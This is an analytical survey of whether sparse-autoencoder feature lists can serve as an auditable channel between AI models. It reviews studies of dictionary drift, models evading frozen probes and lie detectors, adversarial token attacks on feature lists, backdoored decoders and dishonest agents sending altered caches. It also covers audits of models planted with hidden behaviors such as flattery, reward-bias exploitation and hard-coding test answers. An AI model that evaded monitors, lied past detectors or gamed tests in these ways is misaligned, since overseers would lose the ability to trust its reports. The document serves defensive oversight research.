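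Denamganaï also proves that reconstruction scores cannot detect a consistent change of meaning. If the verbalizer swaps words according to a fixed rule and the reconstructor reverses the rule, every score stays the same. Keeping the words' ordinary meanings therefore depends largely on the supervised start. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which the verbalizer started from implausible descriptions instead. Reconstruction quality was nearly the same, but judges found about ten times fewer of the verbalizer's claims plausible.

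Dingeto's most successful remedy changed how the model under study was trained. Small added components had to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, which kept those facts easy to read. Verbalizers trained on the resulting activations stated those facts correctly almost every time in the toy stories, and no codes appeared. In a small pretrained language model, the share of true statements rose from 6% to 44%. The method protects only facts that developers choose in advance, so it could not preserve the meaning of a whole dictionary.

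### What ties each code to its meaning

Feature lists are safe from the simplest kind of swap if the features are labeled after joint training. If training made features 1 and 2 trade places, their labels would trade places too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the entries of a sparse autoencoder are labeled later, by inspection, whereas a natural language autoencoder uses English as the code itself. English words lack this protection, because a reader takes "Rome" to mean Rome whatever the verbalizer uses it for.

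The order of training and labeling therefore matters. Huang and colleagues labeled their features after training the encoder, so further training of the decoder could change how it used those features but not when they were active. If developers kept training the encoder as well, the labels could also become wrong on the sender's side. These errors would not be visible in the log, because a feature list always appears as 16 tidy labels, whereas a text bottleneck that breaks down may produce obvious gibberish.

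The encoder's simplicity is another safeguard. A linear encoder can only compare an activation with fixed directions, so it is far less able to invent content than a verbalizer, which is a complete language model. But Huang and colleagues and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues both kept the model that produced the activations frozen during training. If the sender learned from the receiver's success, it could shape its activations to select whichever features the receiver responded to, and a simple encoder would pass that code along. CycleGAN is a better guide to that case, because the network that wrote the map could learn whatever helped G.

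Developers could test for a private code with a version of Dingeto's second reconstructor. A separate language model would read only the labels and strengths, as an auditor would, and try to answer the same questions as the trained receiver. Training this model on the same feature lists would defeat the test, because it could learn the code from them. If the receiver correctly answered that the user was male and the label reader could only report something about Jeff and Luis, the list would be carrying information that its labels did not show. Developers could repeat the comparison during training, and a widening gap between the two models' accuracy would be a reason to stop and relabel the features, or to freeze the encoder earlier.

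## Experiments: changing or attacking the model under a fixed dictionary

Freezing the encoder keeps the dictionary constant, but the models that use it can still change. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, fine-tune them for new tasks and sometimes train them on readings of their own activations. If an update moves the sender's representation of Paris away from the dictionary's "Paris" direction, that entry may weaken or disappear from the log.

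The remedy depends on the cause. After accidental drift, developers can refit the dictionary to the new model. If training has rewarded the sender for producing a clean log, developers need to remove the dictionary from the training signal. Against a deliberate attack, they need a way to check messages that does not rely on the sender.

### Compression

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Developers usually accept a quantized model if its perplexity has hardly changed. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether a small change in perplexity also means the model's features are intact. Duan ran the original and quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B on the same text, encoded both with the same published SAE, and correlated each feature's strength across the two versions. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9,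 as damaged if it was below 0.5, and as degraded in between.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At seven bits, the model predicted the test text better than the original did, yet nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. When Duan measured perplexity with longer contexts, the six-bit model also had lower perplexity than the original. The features of Pythia-70M, a model about 30 times smaller, degraded in much the same way.

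The weakest features were the least likely to survive. Duan ranked features by the highest strength each one reached in the original model. In Gemma at six bits, 92% of the top quarter survived, but only 5% of the bottom quarter did. The entries an auditor would notice first are therefore fairly safe, but a faint one like "urgent" could easily be lost.

These figures could understate the problem for a message format. If "hotel" became 20% weaker everywhere, its correlation would still be 1, but it might drop out of a top-k list. The figures could also overstate the problem, because Duan used the simplest rounding method, and developers often use others that limit the error more carefully.

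Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, damaged mostly the same features as six-bit quantization. Duan pruned each model until its perplexity was close to that of the six-bit version. Of the features that failed to survive at least one of the two treatments, 79–86% failed to survive both.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report that rare features survive pruning much better than frequent ones. They trained new SAEs on the original and pruned versions of three small models, then looked for features with matching directions. With 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent features are easier to disrupt because they depend on weights shared with many other features.

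That would help auditors, since rare features tend to be specific, but the method may explain part of the result. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds shared only 1–4% of their features by this measure, while the SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models shared 50–80%, most likely because they started from the same random weights. A top-k SAE mainly adjusts a feature when that feature is active, so rare features change less during training and could match simply because their starting weights were the same.

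Borobia and colleagues also tested the case that applies to a message format, where the old dictionary is kept after the model changes. A published SAE explained 98.9% of the variance in the activations of the original Gemma 3 1B, and 97.6% after they removed half the model's weights with Wanda, a pruning method that spares weights with very active inputs. They conclude that developers who prune with Wanda can keep using existing dictionaries up to moderate levels of pruning.

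But the pruned model had practically stopped working, with a perplexity of 34,020 instead of 64. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct a broken model's activations very well, so high variance explained doesn't mean the model still works. Perplexity can also look fine when features are degraded, so developers need to test the features themselves after compression.

A cruder pruning method did leave a visible sign, cutting the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. An auditor would notice the unusually short lists. A top-k format would hide this sign because it always lists the same number of features.

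Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that SAEs trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B did only slightly worse on pruned versions of those models than SAEs trained from scratch on the pruned versions. Retraining from scratch would be a serious problem for an audit log, because the new features would all need new labels. Gupte and colleagues got similar results by pruning the old SAE itself, which keeps its index numbers.

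### Fine-tuning

Most tests suggest that dictionaries stay usable after fine-tuning for longer than Liu's warning that it can shift a model's internal geometry would imply. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced public dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, compared dictionaries trained on a base model with others trained on its instruction-tuned version. When the tuned model used reconstructions from the base dictionaries, its loss rose almost as little as with dictionaries trained on the tuned model itself. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly changes how much weight the model gives to existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter less for predicting the next token. A base dictionary would have no entries for those new features.

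Two other papers measured how much a base model's SAE increases the loss of each version:

| Model | Increase for the base model | Increase for the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.863 | 0.886 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.162 | 0.090 |

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) gives the Gemma figures as evidence that the SAE transfers. It does, but it works about as poorly on the tuned model as on the base model, since both increases more than double the model's perplexity. *Llama Scope* (2024), the source of the Llama figures, cautions that the smaller increase may only mean that chat tasks are less sensitive to errors.

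How well a fixed dictionary works after tuning also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries from the base model worked well on the tuned model at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but clearly less well than dictionaries built for the tuned model at layer 27, the deepest layer tested. A message taken from a middle layer should therefore need less maintenance than one from the end of the network.

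All these tests measure reconstruction, so they could miss a change in where a feature activates. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, followed individual features instead. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on human preferences, using six methods, and used the original model's SAE to measure one feature in each resulting model. One method, ORPO, made the feature much weaker in Llama and Qwen and also clearly harmed both models. Llama's average score on a general chat benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41.

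DPO, a more widely used method, left both models' benchmark scores about the same or slightly higher, but it made preferred and rejected answers harder for a probe to distinguish. Behavior can therefore stay about the same while the activations behind it change. The feature results are weaker evidence than the probe results, because they cover one feature per model and Sinha and colleagues trained their SAEs on only 200,000 tokens.

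*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measured how far the direction for harmful requests moves between a base model and its successors. The researchers trained probes on base models from four families, then applied them to a reasoning model and a chat model that succeeded each one. The direction had rotated by up to 35°, but the probes ranked requests about as accurately as on the base models.

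Rotation might affect a feature list more. Suppose the sender's direction for "hotel" tilts by 35° and its length stays at 5. The old encoder row now gives a score of

5 × cos 35° ≈ 4.1

and the other component, 5 × sin 35° ≈ 2.9, goes to other entries or into the remainder. If every "hotel" message loses the same share, a probe can still rank messages by how much they are about hotels. But the list has a cutoff, and an entry that used to come fifteenth out of 16 could drop out. The paper found a related problem with cutoffs, since a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful.

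Refitting the dictionary is a sensible response to this sort of drift, and it may take little compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations for just the last 25 million tokens of training, a few percent of the usual total. This removed 20–50% of the extra loss the SAEs caused. Karvonen tested the method on unchanged models, so the result is only a guide to how much compute it would take to refit an SAE to a changed one.

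A refitted dictionary also needs its labels checked. If the "hotel" feature keeps index 2 but its direction changes, the label may no longer describe it. Developers could run both versions of the dictionary on a fixed set of texts and relabel any feature that activates in different places.

### Training on internal readings

Some developers now want to use readings of a model's activations to train it. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes the company's aim to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. Critics worry that a model trained this way will learn to change the reading instead of its behavior. Neel Nanda's 2026 post *it is reasonable to research how to use model internals* defends such research as a normal part of AI safety, though he does not know whether using it on frontier models would do more good than harm.

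Suppose developers penalize a sender whenever "urgent" appears in its messages. The sender could stop treating requests as urgent, or it could represent urgency in a direction that the encoder does not pick up. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found both kinds of result, depending on whether the probes changed during training. The simplest of its probes scores an activation h as w · h + b, with a positive score meaning harmful. For each token the model wrote, the training loss was

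max(0, 1 + w · h + b)

which reaches zero once the activation is far enough on the harmless side. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original's.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, both of which readily answered harmful requests. With frozen probes, the loss went to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had moved across the probe's boundary without much change in behavior. When the researchers kept refitting the probes to the changing model, harmfulness fell substantially. The same approach made Qwen3-14B more honest under pressure to lie, raising its share of honest answers from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

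The models did not always improve in the intended way. They almost never openly refused a harmful request, and they often wrote disrupted text or answered as if they had misunderstood. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that "bomb" can mean a very tasty dish. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

A frozen dictionary resembles the frozen probes because each entry compares the activation with a fixed direction. If developers trained a sender to keep certain entries out of its log, those entries could disappear while the behavior remained, and the information might still be in the activations. After training with refitted probes, new probes fitted from scratch had an AUC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before training. New probes could also still detect harmfulness after training with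 frozen probes. So new probes fitted to labeled examples may detect what an old dictionary misses, at least for properties that someone thinks to test.

The training method also matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that probes stayed accurate when used to choose between pairs of answers in preference training. When the researchers instead added a probe penalty while training a model on toxic text, the model partly evaded the probe and became only slightly less toxic than it would have been without the penalty. Newly trained probes were accurate in both cases.

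*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives another reason to be wary of training on dictionary entries. It tested a probe that detects code that cheats on a task. Removing the SAE features most closely aligned with the probe reversed about a third of its classifications when it was applied to the reconstruction, but almost none when it was applied to the original activation. A model could therefore learn to suppress the relevant entries while keeping enough of the same information elsewhere for the probe to work.

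### Reading a frozen copy instead

One way to prevent a model from evading a probe by changing its activations is to run the probe on a different model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own factual errors. The rewards came from probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so the trained model could raise its reward only by writing different text.

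The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors, and the rest came from corrections that the system requested and inserted. After 360 steps of training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, but Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization might make the probes less accurate on the trained model.

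A frozen copy does not guarantee honesty, because a model can also learn which texts a probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a detector that read the original model's activations. A true answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector missed earned 2, and a lie that it caught cost 1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average reward for lying is

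2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

When p is 0.7, that is −0.1, so lying at random is much worse than telling the truth. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, models trained by trial and error with the GRPO algorithm lied in more than 85% of their answers. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector missed.

The models became mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies, or when a strong penalty kept them close to a reference model. Training with DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs was also safer, with deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. Cundy and Gleave also tried a detector based on SAE features, but it did worse than one that read the activations directly. This is discouraging for using a feature list as the reward, because a less accurate detector misses more lies, which the model can then learn to tell.

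Their results also help explain why Prasad and colleagues had more success. When a reward is usually right, a model may earn it more easily by improving than by searching for the reward's mistakes, but this depends on how accurate the reward is and how hard the model searches.

A frozen copy is harder to use with latent messages than with text. Prasad and colleagues could give it the trained model's text, but in a feature channel the message comes directly from the sender's activation. A frozen copy could read the sender's input and produce its own list of features, but that list would not reflect anything the sender had learned to represent differently.

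The safest policy is therefore to keep the dictionary out of all training decisions, not just the loss function. If developers delete training examples with worrying logs, or choose the version of a model with the cleanest logs, they are still selecting for a sender whose logs look good. Training the sender and receiver jointly through the list creates a similar pressure. Developers who accept that pressure could keep a second set of probes, unused in any training decision, and investigate if its readings start to diverge from the log.

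### Inputs chosen to change the list

An honest sender can also produce a misleading log if someone else controls part of its input, such as a web page it reads. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much changing one token can alter the list of active features. They tested public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 on short texts, including harmful requests, news headlines and movie reviews.

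On harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, changes chosen to disrupt the list left only about 20–30% of the original features in place, or three to five entries in a 16-entry message. Other changes nearly doubled the overlap with the list for an unrelated, harmless text. Li and colleagues also tried to switch particular features on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of them, and with about 90% when the goal was only to switch off an active feature. The main exception was a group of features that hardly respond to anything, which they could not switch on.

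Even replacing one word with a synonym left only 66–73% of the features in place, so about five of 16 entries would change. However, none of these synonyms switched on or off the particular features that Li and colleagues were following. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), the SAE features used to detect whether a question was answerable also gave consistent results across five wordings of a prompt template. A few well-chosen features may therefore be fairly robust to ordinary rewording even though the full list is not.

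Li and colleagues argue that the language model's own activations barely changed and that the SAE is at fault. They trained probes for four broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful. After the one-token attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely mentioned the new token.

This shows that the model still recognized the main point of each text, but a probe for one broad property reveals little about the rest of the activation. Some of the texts had only five to ten tokens, so replacing one token can change the content considerably. Part of the change in the list may therefore accurately reflect a change in the activation.

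The risk for a message format depends on what the receiver gets. If the system passes on the original activation, the receiver could still recognize a harmful request while the auditor reads a list that looks harmless. If it passes on only the vector decoded from the list, a false list usually misleads the receiver too, but the log still records what the receiver got. To deceive only the auditor in this second case, an attacker would have to find a harmless-looking list that decodes to nearly the same vector as the original list. Li and colleagues did not test whether their altered lists do this.

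A probe on the sender's activation would be a useful independent check, because the probes were much more robust than the lists. If the probe detected a harmful request and the log contained no sign of one, the system could hold the message for review.

### A tampered decoder

Someone can also change the decoder without changing the labels or index numbers. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed that an altered decoder can add a hidden behavior to an unchanged language model. Their altered decoders made Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B add a harmless, unrequested line of code to the programs they wrote. A variant of the attack aimed to add the line only when the prompt contained a certain cue.

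The encoder was unchanged, so each activation still produced the same indices and strengths. An auditor would read a correct description of the sender's activation while the receiver got something else. Several standard measures of SAE quality sometimes changed only slightly even when the effect on behavior was strong.

Each party could detect tampering after publication by comparing a cryptographic hash of its decoder with that of the published version. This would not help if the published version were already compromised, so developers should also test how the decoder affects the receiver's behavior and treat any dictionary from an outside supplier as untrusted software.

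### Dishonest senders

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studied a team in which some members might be trying to deceive, unlike the senders in the cases so far. Several specialists each saw part of the evidence for a question. Each sent a coordinator its full key-value cache and a short text statement, and a verifier could read only the statement. The caches totaled about 279 megabytes per question.

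With honest specialists and Qwen3-4B, the team answered 22 of 65 questions correctly when the specialists shared caches, and 15 when they shared only text. Unlike in most comparisons of latent and text messages, the agents had different information to share. Removing a specialist whose evidence was essential changed 10 of 21 correct answers. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the sample is small, though the larger Qwen3-8B also did better with caches than with text.

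A dishonest specialist could send a plausible statement with an altered cache. Crudely corrupting the cache left almost no correct answers. A subtler attack, which kept the cache's magnitude normal, went undetected and cut the number of correct answers from 21 to 5. On 100 questions from another test, accuracy fell from 47% to 16%. Checking the text statements did not help, because nothing was wrong with them. A filter for caches of unusual magnitude stopped crude corruption but rejected none of the altered caches in the 100-question test. A trained filter did no better than discarding the same number of messages at random.

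Brito and Baquero had more success with a cryptographic tag that ties each cache to its sender, session and text statement. The system accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 that had changed in transit. But a dishonest specialist can put a valid tag on its own altered cache, so the tag identifies the sender but doesn't prove that the message is honest.

A feature list would make the hidden part of the message smaller and readable, but nobody has repeated these attacks on one. Some would probably become harder, since the receiver would get only combinations of known directions. That protection would disappear if the sender ran its own encoder and could write any list, so the encoder should run outside the sender's control. Even then, a sender with evidence for a hotel in Rome could form an activation that means "hotel in Paris", and the log would correctly record the false message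 it sent.

Catching this requires comparing the message with the evidence. The system could occasionally give the same evidence to a trusted model, ideally an older version of the sender from before any suspect training, and compare the two messages. Li and colleagues' synonym test suggests that requiring an exact match would be too strict. Comparing specific claims, such as which city the hotel is in, should raise fewer false alarms.

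## Audits: what readers learn from feature lists

A dictionary could do well on every test so far and still produce a log too long to be practical to read. A message with 16 features at each of 1,000 token positions has 16,000 entries. If the labels average eight words, the log is 128,000 words long and takes more than eight hours to read at 250 words a minute, compared with about three minutes for 1,000 tokens of ordinary text.

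The first reader of most logs will therefore be another language model, working from labels that a language model wrote. Researchers have tested such readers in audits, where an AI agent uses SAE features to find out what is wrong with a model. These audits look for a lasting trait of the model rather than the content of a particular message, so their results apply only partly to message logs.

### Shortening the log

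Research on single models already produces more feature activations than people can easily read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of them, many about syntax or word choice. Comparing contrasting prompts helped Anthropic's researchers isolate relevant features, but studying transcripts this way remained unwieldy.

One remedy is to describe a whole passage at once. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged a model's activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average. Each turn then gets about 128 features, regardless of length.

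In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and answered 95. The turn-averaged list included a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. An ordinary SAE's list had features for digits and numerical reasoning, so a reader could have learned the topic from it, but not that the answer was wrong.

Averaging also loses detail. Der and colleagues gave a language model the feature labels for a turn and asked it to pick the turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with ordinary features, ranked by their highest strength anywhere in the turn, and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged ones. But when asked which list described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged list in 79.7% of comparisons.

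Averaging feature strengths across a message could hide details that are important to an auditor. A feature that appears at one position out of 1,000, at strength 5, adds only about 0.005 to the average. A single instruction to copy a password could therefore disappear from the summary, and a dishonest sender could exploit this by keeping such instructions short. The summary could help an auditor decide which messages to open, but the auditor would still need the full log.

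The summary and the message could perhaps share a dictionary. Der and colleagues trained a nested SAE in which half the features must reconstruct the turn's average activation and the full set must reconstruct the activation at each position. Its error on individual positions was 16.7% of the activations' squared length, compared with 16.2% for an ordinary SAE. But its feature lists won only 31.5% of the comparisons for completeness, while the purely turn-averaged SAE's lists won 87.9%.

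Another way to shorten the log is to rank entries by their influence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes using gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's behavior. The features in those tests had labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". In a message format, the auditor could rank all 16,000 entries by their estimated effect on the receiver's next action and start with the top fifty. This ranking would also take the receiver into account, which most labels don't. The estimates are approximate, though, and when Der and colleagues checked similar ones against real interventions, the agreement weakened as conversations grew longer.

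The reader of a feature list depends on its labels, however short the list is. The forum post *Automating interpretability with agents* found that some model-written labels were factually wrong and others were correct but unreadable. The post also describes an agent built to test its own hypotheses about a feature, whose labels scored only as well as those from a standard labeling tool. Human experts scored worse than both, which raises some doubt about whether the score measures what a human reader needs.

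### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of an AI reader in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

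An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and could use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The SAE tool used a published dictionary for the original Llama model. It took the 50 strongest features at each position of 50 fixed prompts. These were far too many to read, so a second language model removed features that were only about syntax, then dropped every position whose remaining features did not share a theme. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but an auditor of messages could not filter so freely, because an odd combination of features might be a sign of a private code.

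The agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many openings for the model to continue as plain text. SAEs provided little benefit for any of the four kinds of training.

SAE features did help the agent with one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because the SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy. Other tools did better on this model. Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations, led to 14 successes, and two of the prompting tools led to 15 each.

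In another case, the audited model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code. The SAE gave the agents relevant evidence, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with other tools and call it a tool-to-agent gap. They suggest that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis.

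I would expect

 an auditor of messages to do somewhat better, since that auditor often has hypotheses in advance, such as a leaked password or a plan to avoid oversight. The log would also cover the messages in question, whereas the agent in *AuditBench* had to work from 50 prompts it did not choose. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Still, the evidence so far gives little reason to assume that a model will notice what matters in a feature list.

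### A planted motive

A comparison by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives a more specific reason why SAEs can fail. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a motive that researchers had planted for an earlier audit. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

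An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated. It could win only if its report established the root cause of the odd behaviors, which was that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

The researchers trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, at the same layer of the target. Neither tool's training text included the invented study. With the natural language autoencoder, agents could find the root cause even without access to the target's training data. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any setup. It had features for individual quirks, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

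Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace this to the SAE's training data. An SAE learns entries for concepts that occur often and directly in that data, so it may have none for a rare concept or one the model inferred from many documents. An earlier version of the audit supports this explanation. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study.

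The natural language autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the target, so it already encoded some implicit information about the study. Its results also depended on the layer it was trained on. The output of a version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, they found the invented documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave no further benefit.

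A dictionary used as a message format may have no entry for anything the sender learned after the dictionary was published. A message about such a topic would appear in the log as a mixture of the nearest entries, with whatever they don't capture left in the remainder.

### Where features have helped

SAEs have a better record in some other audits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 agent that investigated the same kind of planted motive. It succeeded 13% of the time on its own, and 42% when another agent combined findings from many parallel runs. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Three of the four human teams in the original contest found the hidden objective, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the teams' success depended crucially on access to the training data.

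Laboratories have also used SAE features when testing new models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's tests, Anthropic says it tried using the features to investigate the model's behavior. One investigation concerned an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The user asked the model to run a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

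The output of a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out an answer in advance and used it instead of the tool's result. SAE features supported this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than a feature for the 92 in the tool's result. The investigators already had a suspicious answer and a specific explanation to check, so they did not have to search a long list of features for something unexpected.

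Google DeepMind's interpretability team got less encouraging results. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detectors' training data. Detectors built on SAE features did worse on these new kinds than linear probes on the full activations. Training the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

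Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied to results of this kind in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, arguing that SAEs do badly when researchers already know which concept they want to detect, but are useful for finding concepts that nobody had specified. Google DeepMind also kept working on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

The reply fits the case for using probes on concepts that auditors already know they care about. But SAEs added little in *AuditBench*, where the investigator has to find a hidden behavior without knowing what it is. Feature lists may be the better tool for discovery in principle, while readers are not yet good enough at using them.

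### Concepts without sentences

Even a better reader could misunderstand a feature list, because the list does not show how the features relate to each other. If the labels at one position are "attack", "server" and "prevent", the message might be "prevent the attack on the server" or "attack the server before anyone can prevent it". The auditor would not know whether to be worried, even if every label were accurate.

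Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as the difference between concepts and propositions. "Server" is a concept, while "the server is under attack" is a proposition, which can be true or false. In his example, a system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

Readers need to know the system's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Chalmers suggests that running an SAE alongside a model could produce a log of active concepts, which is close to what a message format would record. He regards this as only a step towards a log of what the system believes and wants.

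The order of the entries cannot supply what is missing, because the decoder ignores it.

Position is more promising because, if the sender processes a sentence word by word, "prevent" might appear in the log before "attack", and an auditor could partly reconstruct the sentence. But activations also collect information from earlier positions. Der and colleagues cite evidence that the activation at a period summarizes the sentence before it, so all three concepts could appear in one list. In a message made of latent steps, the positions do not correspond to words.

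The dictionary could instead have features for whole propositions. Chalmers mentions one that seems to represent that a piece of code is unsafe, and the turn-averaged feature for incorrect puzzle answers comes close. But a dictionary cannot have a feature for every proposition. With 100 possible actors, 100 actions and 100 targets, 300 entries cover the concepts, but there are a million simple propositions, or two million with their negations. The running example's dictionary has 32,768 entries. A much larger one could hold more propositions, but features in larger dictionaries tend to be less reliable.

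A fourth option is to work out which concepts belong together. Chalmers describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2024) in which one probe identified names, another identified countries, and a binding probe matched each name to a country. The result was a list of propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method relies on a small part of the activation space where the vectors for connected concepts have similar values. Chalmers suggests combining it with SAEs, but says much work remains, since the experiment used a small artificial world with fixed types of fact.

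In a message format, the binding probe would have to work on the decoded vector, and an SAE might discard the information the probe uses. Designers could add a training penalty to preserve that information, as Deshpande did for other properties.

They could also use pairs of opposite messages to test how serious the problem is. If both messages produce the same list and the receiver gets only the decoded vectors, the receiver cannot tell them apart. The format would then be unsuitable for the task, but the auditor would not be missing any information the receiver had. It would be worse if the receiver responded correctly to each message but a model that read only the labels could not tell them apart. The difference would then be in the feature strengths, or in features whose labels failed to describe it.

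Attitudes are harder to recover. Chalmers points out that a feature labeled "sycophancy" may be active because a model is being sycophantic, without the model representing the concept. Similarly, when "avoiding suspicion" appears in a log, the sender might be hiding something, describing someone who is, or warning the receiver about them.

### Cost and invention

Text explanations can express whole propositions and attitudes, but they take far more computation than feature lists. In the running example, the dictionary's encoder multiplies a 4,096-dimensional activation by a matrix with 32,768 rows, which takes about 134 million multiplications per position. A natural language autoencoder built on a model of 8 billion parameters needs roughly 4 trillion multiplications at about 500 tokens per activation, or 30,000 times as many.

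Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A feature format creates its log with almost no extra compute, because the encoder must produce the list to send the message anyway.

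Text explanations would not reduce the auditor's reading either. At 500 tokens per position, explaining a message of 1,000 positions would take about 375,000 words, nearly three times as many as the labels contain.

The SAE's linear encoder is also much less able to introduce false details than a verbalizer, whose descriptions often include them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbalizer's claims about a text's general theme were more often true than its specific claims, and that claims recurring at several positions were more reliable. They therefore read the explanations mainly for themes, which loses some of the precision that makes sentences attractive.

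Feature labels can also contain invented details, but the labeling model introduces them once per feature, while a verbalizer can introduce new ones in every message, and auditors have to catch each one. Auditors can test the label for the "hotel" feature, correct it, and apply the correction to every log that contains the feature.

A program could screen every feature list, and a natural language autoencoder could then explain only the positions the program flags. If it flagged ten positions out of 1,000, the explanations would total about 5,000 tokens, which a person could read in a quarter of an hour. The screening would still miss anything the dictionary has no entry for, so the system should also choose some positions at random to be explained.
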